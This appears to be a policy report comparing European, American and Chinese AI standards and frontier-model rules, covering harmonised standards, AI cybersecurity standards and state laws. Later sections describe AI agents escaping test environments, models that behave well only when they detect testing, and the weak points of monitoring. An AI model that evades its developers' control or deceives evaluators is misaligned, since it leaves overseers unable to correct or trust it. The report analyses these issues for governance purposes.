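JTC 21 is unusually large. Hennessy and Mügge count more than 1,000 experts, and 40 projects by November 2025, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards. The Commission has also been more involved than usual. It told a campaign group that several of its officials were following the discussions to keep the standards in line with the Act. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also intervened when drafts in JTC 21 or SC 42 conflicted with the law, but the researchers treat this account cautiously because they had few sources.

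Concern about foreign influence led the EU to amend its law in 2022 so that only national standards bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held too many votes, especially in ETSI, the European telecom standards body. Hennessy and Mügge also link the change to rising geopolitical tension. Large American technology companies still send experts to JTC 21, and civil society groups complain that these companies have captured its work.

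### Two meanings of risk

JTC 21 wrote its own standards on quality management and risk management, mainly because SC 42's management and risk standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, serve a different purpose from the Act. Adopting the SC 42 standards would have let it finish sooner.

ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be positive. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Its high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the organisation's objectives are.

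A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has the objectives of winning customers and avoiding lawsuits. If the software wrongly rejects a few qualified applicants with disabilities, who never find out why, the risk to those objectives is small, since few victims will sue and customers are unlikely to notice. The company could follow the ISO process honestly and accept that risk. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing.

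The two approaches can overlap. An organisation can make respect for people's rights an objective, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to consider how its systems affect people. But organisations choose their own objectives, and a regulator can't let them decide whether the law's protections matter. Quality management raises the same problem, because a 42001 certificate covers the organisation, while a regulator needs to know whether a particular product meets the legal requirements.

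This legal mismatch would exist even without competition between the powers. SC 42 began work on both international standards before the EU passed the Act, so it could hardly have designed them to satisfy the Act.

### What Europe took from ISO and IEC

Europe adopted SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, so engineers in both systems use many of the same definitions. It also published a European edition of ISO/IEC 23894, which is useful as voluntary guidance, but following it doesn't create a presumption that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

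Hennessy and Mügge found that about 20 of SC 42's 82 published or planned documents overlapped with JTC 21's programme and counted as contributions to harmonised standards. One of these documents is a specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning. The Commission can take part in SC 42's discussions as a non-voting liaison member.

The European and international standards are therefore only partly fragmented. A company that already keeps risk records under ISO/IEC 23894 can reuse many of them, but it has to reassess each risk from the point of view of the people affected. *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' summary of a brief by John Seaman of the French institute Ifri, reports that Chinese and European priorities diverge. Seaman recommends channelling AI standards work through established bodies such as ISO and IEC to avoid a deeper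 split. That could preserve a common vocabulary and test methods, but it wouldn't settle which harms each law should prevent.

### The delays and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission originally wanted the harmonised standards by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that date, and by then its leaders expected the work to run into 2026. The draft standard on quality management was the first to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, about nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Companies would have needed much of that time to prepare.

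On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start to apply once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date agreed in May 2026 |
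|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A postponement delays the requirements without changing them, so it is the opposite of acceleration but not dilution in the usual sense. It still leaves people affected by these systems without the protection for another 12 to 16 months.

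### American pressure or unfinished standards?

The United States pressed the EU throughout this period. Vice President Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025, and in April the American mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. When the Commission confirmed the Code on 1 August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported. Later that month President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. On 24 November Commerce Secretary Lutnick told European ministers that looser digital rules could help them get lower steel tariffs. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus five days earlier, so his offer can't have caused the proposal, though the earlier threats could have contributed.

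The EU postponed the rules whose standards were late, which also burden many European manufacturers. The duties for developers of the most capable models and the powers to enforce them took effect on the original dates, and the Commission is now considering cases against two American developers. This suggests that American pressure was not the main cause of the postponement, because the EU would then have retreated first on the rules for the most capable models, which fall mostly on American companies and which the US administration attacked by name.

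The difficulty of drafting the standards explains that pattern better. JTC 21 had to turn broad legal aims into tests engineers can carry out, and get national delegations to agree on them. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of deciding how much bias is acceptable. That decision would be just as hard if the United States had no objection to the Act.

Although the standards were late, the EU didn't have to postpone the rules, and its choice to do so was partly political. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when suitable standards are missing, though these would also have taken time. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause. They had commercial reasons to want less regulation, regardless of Washington's position.

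Competition with the United States and China made their request more persuasive. According to Hennessy and Mügge, by the autumn of 2025 American developers had produced over half of the world's large AI models and Chinese developers a quarter, while the EU had 30. Many European politicians worried that strict rules would widen the gap. Rivalry probably made the postponement easier to accept, but a decision was needed because the standards were unfinished.

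## The growth of AI cybersecurity standards

While JTC 21 was missing its deadlines for the AI Act, the telecom standards body ETSI turned a British text on AI cybersecurity into a European standard in about ten months. This suggests that security standards have developed faster than safety standards since 2024. The dates and the level of detail partly support this, but the number of documents is inconclusive.

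### Counting the documents

The count below covers finished documents from ISO/IEC, ETSI, CEN-CENELEC, NIST and TC260 that date from 2024 or later and deal specifically with AI. Each document counts as security or safety by its main subject. A text with later versions or regional copies counts once. The count excludes texts on terminology, data quality, bias, general testing or auditing. A document is doubtful if it mixes the two subjects or deals with AI's effects in general.

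Three documents clearly concern security. NIST finalized its updated catalogue of attacks on machine learning in March 2025, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). ETSI (2025) announced its specification that April, and ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 in October 2026. One of the documents that less clearly concern security, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), applies cybersecurity methods to AI agents that act without instructions.

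| Date | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety | Safety |
| 2024 | TC260-003, later GB/T 45654, generative AI services | Doubtful: mostly tests content |
| April 2024 | ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Safety |
| September 2024 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, three versions | Doubtful: covers both |
| March 2025 | NIST AI 100-2, attacks on machine learning | Security |
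| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223, later EN 304 223 | Security |
| 2025 | ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Doubtful: covers effects in general |
| September 2025 | TC260's guide to AI emergencies | Doubtful: covers both |
| October 2026 | ISO/IEC 27090, threats to AI systems | Security |
| October 2026 | Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Doubtful: covers both |

The table has three security documents, two safety documents and five doubtful ones. If all the doubtful cases counted as safety, safety would lead by seven to three. The table is only a sample, and with totals this close, a few additions could change the order. SESEC reports that TC260 alone has published over 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security. The table omits some of those that concern AI. It has no entry for CEN and CENELEC because it doesn't count their copies of ISO/IEC texts separately, and JTC 21's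 main standards for the AI Act were still unfinished in May 2026.

The two documents that are clearly about safety date from 2024, while the three that are clearly about security have all appeared since March 2025, although NIST's replaced an earlier edition. The ETSI text is also more demanding than much of the safety material, since it contains dozens of AI-specific requirements and TR 5469 contains none.

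### From a British code to a European standard

The European standard began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government asked for views between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. After the consultation, the UK government added a principle on retiring AI systems or transferring them to a new owner. It published the Code on 31 January 2025, with 13 principles for five stages of a system's life:

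| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Make staff aware of threats; design for security; manage risks; enable human responsibility |
| Development | Protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test the system |
| Deployment | Communicate with users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Provide security updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
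| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

A company that connects an AI assistant to its email and payroll systems must give the assistant only the permissions it needs, so an assistant that drafts replies shouldn't be able to change anyone's salary. The company must also log what the assistant and its users do. Developers must keep separate environments for building and tuning models, with technical controls on access.

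Other provisions of the British Code are looser. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential model weights, but the Code doesn't specify what kind of attacker the protections should stop, while the EU's Code of Practice is much more precise about this. The British Code also recommends, but doesn't require, independent security testers and features that allow human oversight.

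ETSI announced TS 104 223, the technical specification based on the Code, on 23 April 2025, less than three months after the Code came out. The specification has the same number of principles as the British Code and divides them into the same number of provisions, 72, so the committee probably kept the Code's structure intact. The committee could still have softened the wording within a provision, but the matching numbers make it less likely that members cut the awkward parts.

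The specification then became a full European standard, EN 304 223. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the draft dates from September 2025 and ETSI adopted the final version on 8 December. The headings of the 13 principles barely changed from the British ones. ETSI reports that national standards organisations approved the text by vote. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, which the specification had not required them to do.

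ETSI's EN 304 223 is still voluntary for companies. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no associated EU directive or regulation, so it doesn't appear to be a harmonised standard for the AI Act. ETSI has also written a guide to the standard and a method for checking conformity with it. A further report, which ETSI described as forthcoming, will apply the standard's principles to generative AI. Its subjects include deepfakes, disinformation and copyright, which go well beyond protecting a system from attackers.

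Rivalry with China is unlikely to be why the Code became a European standard so quickly, in ten months. The British government justified its plan by citing the particular weaknesses of AI systems and companies' need for clear requirements, and didn't mention a competitor. ETSI also received a nearly finished text that had already been through a public consultation. Much of the content was older still, because the Code built on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners.

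When the UK government (2025) published its Code, it promised to revise the Code to match ETSI's eventual standard, which made adoption easier and avoided maintaining a rival national version. The sources listed in EN 304 223 include American agencies, German and Australian authorities, Google, Cisco, Amazon and OpenAI, but no Chinese organisation. The standard is therefore good evidence that allies can agree on AI security, but little evidence of whether China would join them.

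### ISO/IEC 27090 and the American drafts

China takes part in ISO and IEC, whose main text on AI security is ISO/IEC 27090. The information-security subcommittee, SC 27, wrote it, rather than the AI subcommittee, SC 42. It gives organisations guidance on threats such as model theft and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. According to ISO's summary, quoted in *ISO/IEC 27090*, established cybersecurity practices remain essential.

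SC 27 started work on the document in 2022 and published it on 14 October 2026, so security texts can take as long as safety texts when a large international committee writes them from scratch. The subcommittee chose the subject well before the United States and Britain renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and Britain's consultation on its Code also predates the renaming. The new political preference for the word "security" therefore didn't start these projects, though it may have helped them.

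American work has moved slowly despite official enthusiasm for security. NIST is writing a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting AI-enabled attacks (NIST). Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller draft that year. Working sessions followed in April and May, but in the autumn NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence") still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

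NIST's control overlays are more practical. A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring an administrator to approve new accounts, and NIST already has a large catalogue of them called SP 800-53. An overlay selects and adapts the controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. By October 2026 NIST had released a concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay, but not the overlays for agents and developers, which matter more for frontier models.

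Two newer NIST drafts also deal with security. One analyses the security of AI data centres (NIST). The other classifies attacks on AI agents and ways to limit the damage. NIST (2026) released it on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The count above excludes all these drafts. If NIST finishes them all, the security total will more than double.

CAISI launched its own programme on agents in February 2026. It has three parts: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agent security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know who owns the agent and what the owner has authorised. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) states the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so competition is an explicit motive.

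CAISI and NIST collected comments on agent security and identity in March and April. By late October, NIST had published a summary of the comments on identity (NIST) and the second post in a blog series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). These are early steps towards a standard and don't yet amount to acceleration. China's mandatory standard on agents is due by the end of 2027 and may well be finished first.

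### Why security requirements cross borders more easily

Chinese, American and European companies all face the familiar threats of theft and sabotage, so they can agree on AI security measures like disabling stolen passwords without sharing political values. Safety requirements often raise harder questions, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable or which answers a chatbot should refuse to give.

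Committees can also borrow existing tests and controls, such as access limits, backups and activity logs, which are much older than large language models. A tester can check access limits by trying to open a restricted file, or can try to hijack an agent, as CAISI did in its DeepSeek evaluation. The results still need interpretation, but testers know what a failure looks like, which they don't for many frontier risks, as the trouble with capability thresholds showed.

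Developers also have an unusually direct commercial interest in security. A developer whose weights are stolen loses something it spent a fortune to make, and its business customers want assurance that an assistant won't leak their data. The developer therefore gets much of the benefit of good security, whereas preventing a pandemic mostly benefits people who will never be its customers.

Some Chinese proposals already resemble the British requirements. At TC260's meetings in spring 2026, SESEC heard about a planned standard on how agents handle data. It would limit agents to approved connections, have them pass on as little background information as possible, and check their actions whenever they use an outside tool. The British rule on permissions is also based on the idea that a system should have no more access than its task requires. TC260 also set up a study group to compare Chinese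 and international cybersecurity standards and help prepare Chinese proposals for the international bodies.

Security standards can still be controversial. WAPI was a security standard, and its secret cipher and list of approved partners gave China control over who could implement it. A requirement to keep logs gives no one such control. Security measures should be adopted most readily across borders when any company can carry them out with its own tools, and least readily when they involve a government's secrets or a list of approved suppliers.

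### When there is no attacker

Standards against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) or weight theft start from the assumption that somebody is attacking the system. They don't ask whether the model itself deceives its developers or escapes their oversight. Several controls help with both problems anyway, as four requirements in the British Code illustrate:

| Requirement | Effect on an attacker | Effect on a model acting on its own |
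|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | A hijacked agent can do less damage | An agent that misjudges its task can do less damage |
| Separate development environments | Intruders have more trouble reaching training data | An agent under test has more barriers to cross |
| Log actions | Investigators can trace a break-in | Staff can see what the agent did, though not always why |
| Protect confidential weights | Thieves have more trouble copying the model | The model has more trouble copying itself |

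NIST has recognised part of the overlap between AI safety and security. NIST (2025) suggested that it could add to its overlays by linking its security controls to CAISI's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Stronger access controls, for example, can serve both safety and security by keeping a dangerous model away from criminals.

The agents that left their test environments in 2026 are harder to classify, because their intrusions were both security breaches and failures of control. Experts interviewed for *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) said the test environments had lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools. Better conventional security would probably have prevented some of the incidents.

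It's unclear how much EN 304 223 would have helped. Its scope excludes academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them. It covers a company testing a model for release, but it's less clear whether it covers an internal research model that the company never means to deploy. The British rule on separate environments is also mainly meant to keep training data in the right place, not to contain an agent that tries to escape.

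The American guidance of October 2026 directly addresses that danger. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting, and links them to existing cybersecurity controls. For instance, it advises developers to prepare rules for shutting down a test and to check that containment works before restarting it. The incidents are enough to explain the guidance, which came out within months of them.

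Monitoring remains the weak point. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend that humans help test the controls.

Even a complete log may not reveal deception, because a model that detects a test and behaves well during it will leave a record of only good behaviour. The British Code recommends checking logs for unexpected changes, but the causes it gives as examples are data drift and data poisoning. Its closest provision to a check for hidden intentions is a recommendation to monitor a model's internal states where this would help against security threats. A developer could meet every requirement in the Code without testing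 whether its model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring.

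## One AI model under American, Chinese and European requirements

Security standards cover only part of what a developer must do to offer a model in several countries. Suppose a company with yearly sales of $10 billion releases a new model on 31 December 2026, having used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. Anyone can download the weights, and the company also runs a chatbot and an agent service for the public in the United States, China and the EU. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Such a company would be unusual, because the leading American developers don't offer their models in China and no Chinese developer has signed the Code.

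### American state laws on frontier models

Federal rules require very little of this company. The executive order of June 2026 focuses on hacking ability and is voluntary, though Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests it could become a basis for stronger oversight. The draft order called for 90 days of early access, and some industry officials pushed to cut this to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Commercial pressure therefore probably contributed to the final figure of 30.

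Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, the country's first frontier AI safety law, is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

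- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles models that get round oversight inside the company. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

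New York's law uses nearly the same definitions, as the text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois lawmakers passed a third law in June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. They still differ in some ways:

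| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with anonymous internal reporting |

Only California's law is in force on the day of the hypothetical release. None of the three sets a maximum level of risk or lets the state block a model for being dangerous.

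The California and New York laws also give international standards a small legal role by requiring a company's framework to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Since SC 42 has published nothing specific to frontier risk, companies can do little more than cite general standards such as ISO/IEC 23894. A frontier standard from INCITS or SC 42 would be relevant to these laws as soon as it was published.

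Congress may yet replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that a safety group criticised as too weak. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

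### Five issues in three markets

The table below shows the company's position on the day of release. The American column combines federal and California rules. The European column assumes the company has signed the Code; otherwise it would have to meet the AI Act's duties in another way. TC260's content test is formally voluntary, but the table lists it as a duty because companies rely on it to register their services in China.

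| Issue | United States | China | European Union | Could one test result serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Must publish and follow its own plan for assessing the risk. May let CAISI test the model. Need not reach a set result. | Must pass a general content test. May follow advice to filter weapons material from training data. Need not test for weapons help. | Must test for it and find the risk acceptable before release. May choose its own risk tiers. Need not publish full results. | Partly. One study could serve the US and the EU, but China doesn't ask for it. |
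| Cyberattack capability | Must cover attacks that a model carries out unsupervised. May give the government early access. Need not obtain a licence. | May follow the Framework's advice on AI-driven attacks. Need not test the model's hacking ability. | Must test whether the model helps with large, sophisticated attacks. | Partly. The federal test is classified, so its results can't easily be reused. |
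| Loss of control | Must cover it in its plan, including for internal use. May adopt the outside checks in the White House accord. Need not install a shutdown mechanism. | May follow advice on emergency stops. Need not test for it. A mandatory standard on agents is due by the end of 2027. | Must test for it and guard against deliberate underperformance in tests. | Partly. The US and the EU could use the same evidence. China's planned standard concerns shutdown, logs and human intervention. |
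| Political content | May set its own policy. Need not test. | Must test for violations of "core socialist values" and for refusing too many political questions. | Must assess manipulation of large populations. Need not follow a political line. | No. The same answer can be right in one country and wrong in another. |
| Open release | Must publish a risk summary by release day. Need not obtain approval. | Must register its public services. May follow advice on open models. Need not, as far as the rules show, register the weights themselves. | Must find the risk acceptable even though users can remove safeguards, or withhold the weights. | Partly. A test without safeguards could inform all three, but China would still need its content test. |

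The rows on weapons and open release are the most instructive. All three powers recognise the weapons risk, but their tests measure different things. The open-release row shows how a test result that is valid for a company's own service can be misleading for the model's released weights.

### One weapons risk, two kinds of test

To measure whether the model helps people make weapons, the company could run an experiment with two groups of volunteers who have little scientific training. Both groups plan a safe laboratory task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. The first group uses only the internet, and the second also uses the model. If the second group does much better, the model has helped its users, an effect researchers call "uplift".

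The company could use the study's result in Europe for the risk estimate that the Code requires. The study's comparison with the internet would also be useful in California, where the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

China's registration test instead counts how many of the chatbot's answers contain prohibited content. An answer that repeats an encyclopaedia article on nerve gas might count against the chatbot, even though a reader could find the same information online. A chatbot that refuses every direct question about nerve gas would do well, even if it would help someone make the gas when they split the work into innocent-looking steps. A European regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a 93% score about whether the chatbot would help someone make a weapon.

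*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a study of American and Chinese documents, found the same difference in a benchmark from CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank. An early version listed hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was how much an AI system added to what a weapon-maker could already do with the internet.

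These requirements are fragmented in that passing the Chinese test doesn't help with the European one, but they don't conflict. The company can run both tests, though this takes more work, and China's rules don't prevent it from measuring uplift.

### What open weights change

Suppose the model, with its safeguards on, helps with 2% of dangerous requests. Someone then downloads the weights and retrains it for a day, after which it helps with 80%. The figures are invented, but the problem is real, and TC260 describes it in version 3.0 of its Framework.

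Under the EU Code, the second figure matters most, because testers have to draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, and an attacker with the weights can retrain the model. If the company can't justify the resulting risk, it has to withhold the weights, though it could still offer the model through its own servers. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

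In California, the company might never produce the second figure. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts as a deployment, and the company must publish a summary of its assessments by release day. But those assessments follow the company's own framework, which doesn't have to include a test of a retrained model. In China, the content test applies to the service people use, with its filters on, so it would produce a figure closer to the first.

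After the release, there may be no one responsible for a dangerous copy. The user who retrained it is a "frontier developer" under SB 53 only if they also used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original company remains responsible for its own model but can't repair or recall the copies. The rules on protecting weights no longer help either, because California's covers only "unreleased" weights and no one needs to steal a file that anyone can download.

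### Naming a risk and regulating it

The powers agree most on which risks to name. California's law, the EU Code and TC260's Framework all include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but their lists differ in scope. California's cyber category covers only attacks without meaningful human supervision, so it excludes the help a model gives a criminal gang that directs it step by step. The EU Code includes such help. It also names large-scale manipulation, which California leaves out. Siddiqui and colleagues found limited recognition of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability in China, although Chinese regulators have long paid attention to algorithms that can influence public opinion.

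Thresholds differ more. The imaginary model exceeds both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's systemic-risk duties but none of the states' frontier rules. China's registration duty depends on whether a company offers a service to the public, so a much smaller model can face the full content test.

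The disclosure rules differ in who receives the information. In California, the public gets a summary. In the EU, the AI Office gets a detailed report, and the public may get nothing. In China, the regulator gets the assessment as part of registration.

Incident reporting rules also differ. Suppose the company's agent escapes from a test, enters another firm's servers and copies its customer records, but nobody is hurt. If the AI Act applies to the test, which lawyers dispute, the company would probably have five days to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under TC260's emergency guide, the event would count as a data leak or a cyberattack, and the company would have to notify regulators if it was significant. In California, the company might not have to report it at all, because most of the law's triggers require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model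 deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Enforcement varies most. Chinese regulators can act before launch by refusing to register a service. The European Commission can order a recall and fine this company up to $300 million, which is 3% of its sales. From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those penalties apply if a company hides an incident, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework, so writing a lenient framework and following it would not trigger them.

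### What comparisons of the documents found

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of American and Chinese texts. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and sorted 430 passages by risk and by method of governance. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team didn't formally measure how consistently different readers sorted the passages.

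The two countries' documents agreed more about the risks than about how to govern them. Overlap was weak for only one of eight kinds of risk, privacy, but for five of 12 approaches to governance, including risk assessment, disclosure and liability. Overlap on dangerous capabilities was moderate, with fairly strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons and less on models that evade control.

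The study's American evidence is out of date. Documents from the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked before the study was published. To keep the comparison national, the study also excluded state laws, which now contain most of the American duties on frontier risk. In China, TC260 published the first version of its Framework after the study's documents were collected, so the study probably understates China's current attention to loss of control.

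*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares the EU, the United States, Britain and China using policy documents, academic literature, interviews and case studies. It finds that China's centralised system allows fast action but limits public transparency and outside oversight, while the decentralised American system can lead to uneven enforcement. Because the study focuses on uses such as medical diagnosis and facial recognition, it is more useful on enforcement than on frontier testing. Al-Maamari also warns that translations may miss nuances in the Chinese texts.

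The World Internet Conference report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Sixteen countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling how AI is deployed. The ratings cover whether a country has such arrangements but not whether they are compatible with another country's, so two countries could both score well while requiring different tests.

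### Agreement on deadly risks and fragmented rules

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that governments increasingly recognise the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that people can't reliably control. It also argues that agreement is growing on a computing threshold, tests before release and prompt incident reports.

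The table supports the first part of this argument, except on manipulation, but the rest is overstated. The article suggests a common threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, but the EU's threshold is at least ten times lower. The article also places a tier of TC260's Framework near 10²⁶, although the Framework grades systems by their use, scale and intelligence. China does require tests before a public launch, but they mostly concern content rather than the four dangers.

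*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI governance is becoming "increasingly fragmented and convoluted". Much of its concern is with the number of standards. One dataset it cites contains more than 1,400 related to AI, and companies are unsure which to follow. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but the complaint does fit the imaginary company. The company needs a California framework, a European model report and a Chinese registration file, and in 2027 it will have to report some incidents to New York within 72 hours.

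The table gives less support to the idea that the powers' safety rules are incompatible. In the four rows other than political content, the company can comply in one market without breaking a rule in another. The rules on political content do conflict, but the company can run a filtered service in China and a different one elsewhere. A single set of public weights can't satisfy both China's content rules and those of the other markets, though China's content test applies to the service rather than to the downloadable weights.

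Domestic causes explain most of the differences between the three sets of requirements. The Chinese Communist Party wants control over public information, American states acted while Congress was still debating, and the EU built its rules around a regulator that can demand evidence. Rivalry probably has more influence on what the governments can share. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that the American process for measuring cyber capabilities is classified, and export controls could also limit the sharing of tests of AI models' weapons capabilities. If China required a detailed uplift study, an American developer might need a US government licence before submitting it.

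## Singapore, Britain, South Korea and Japan as brokers

When secrecy or export controls keep rivals from sharing tests, a third country can act as a broker by bringing experts from both sides together, drafting a text both can accept, or running tests both trust. Singapore, Britain, South Korea and Japan have each tried at least one of these. Because a well-attended meeting may leave every standard unchanged, a broker is better judged by whether its work led anyone to change a standard's wording or a way of testing models.

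The four countries work through forums with different members:

| Forum | Broker | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore | Researchers from companies and universities | Researchers from universities and laboratories, joined by companies in 2026 |
| SC 42's testing standards | Singapore and South Korea | National delegation | National delegation |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Britain | CAISI is a member | Not a member |
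| Seoul standards summit | South Korea | Member of ISO and IEC | Member of ISO and IEC |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Japan | G7 member, and several companies report | Not a G7 member |

### Singapore

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, but not from large developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. Everyone took part in a personal capacity, so the meeting did not commit the American or Chinese government to anything.

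The participants agreed that researchers should study how to assess a model's risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them after release. The topics include tests for loss of control, technical "red lines", and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it. The document leaves out policy, so it doesn't propose where a red line should be. That probably made agreement easier, since nobody has to comply with a research agenda.

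For standards writers, the most useful idea in Song and colleagues' paper is "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that competitors lose little by sharing. They give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which cooperate on aviation safety while competing for the same airlines. They think risk thresholds, some risk evaluations and risk-management standards could qualify.

A second meeting in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries. The contributors now included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, and two people from the state think tank CAICT. The published affiliations include the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes but not CAISI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has a new section on preparing society for AI failures and a new companion report on agents, whose ten principles include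 giving an agent few permissions and making sure that people can interrupt it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives as well as better science.

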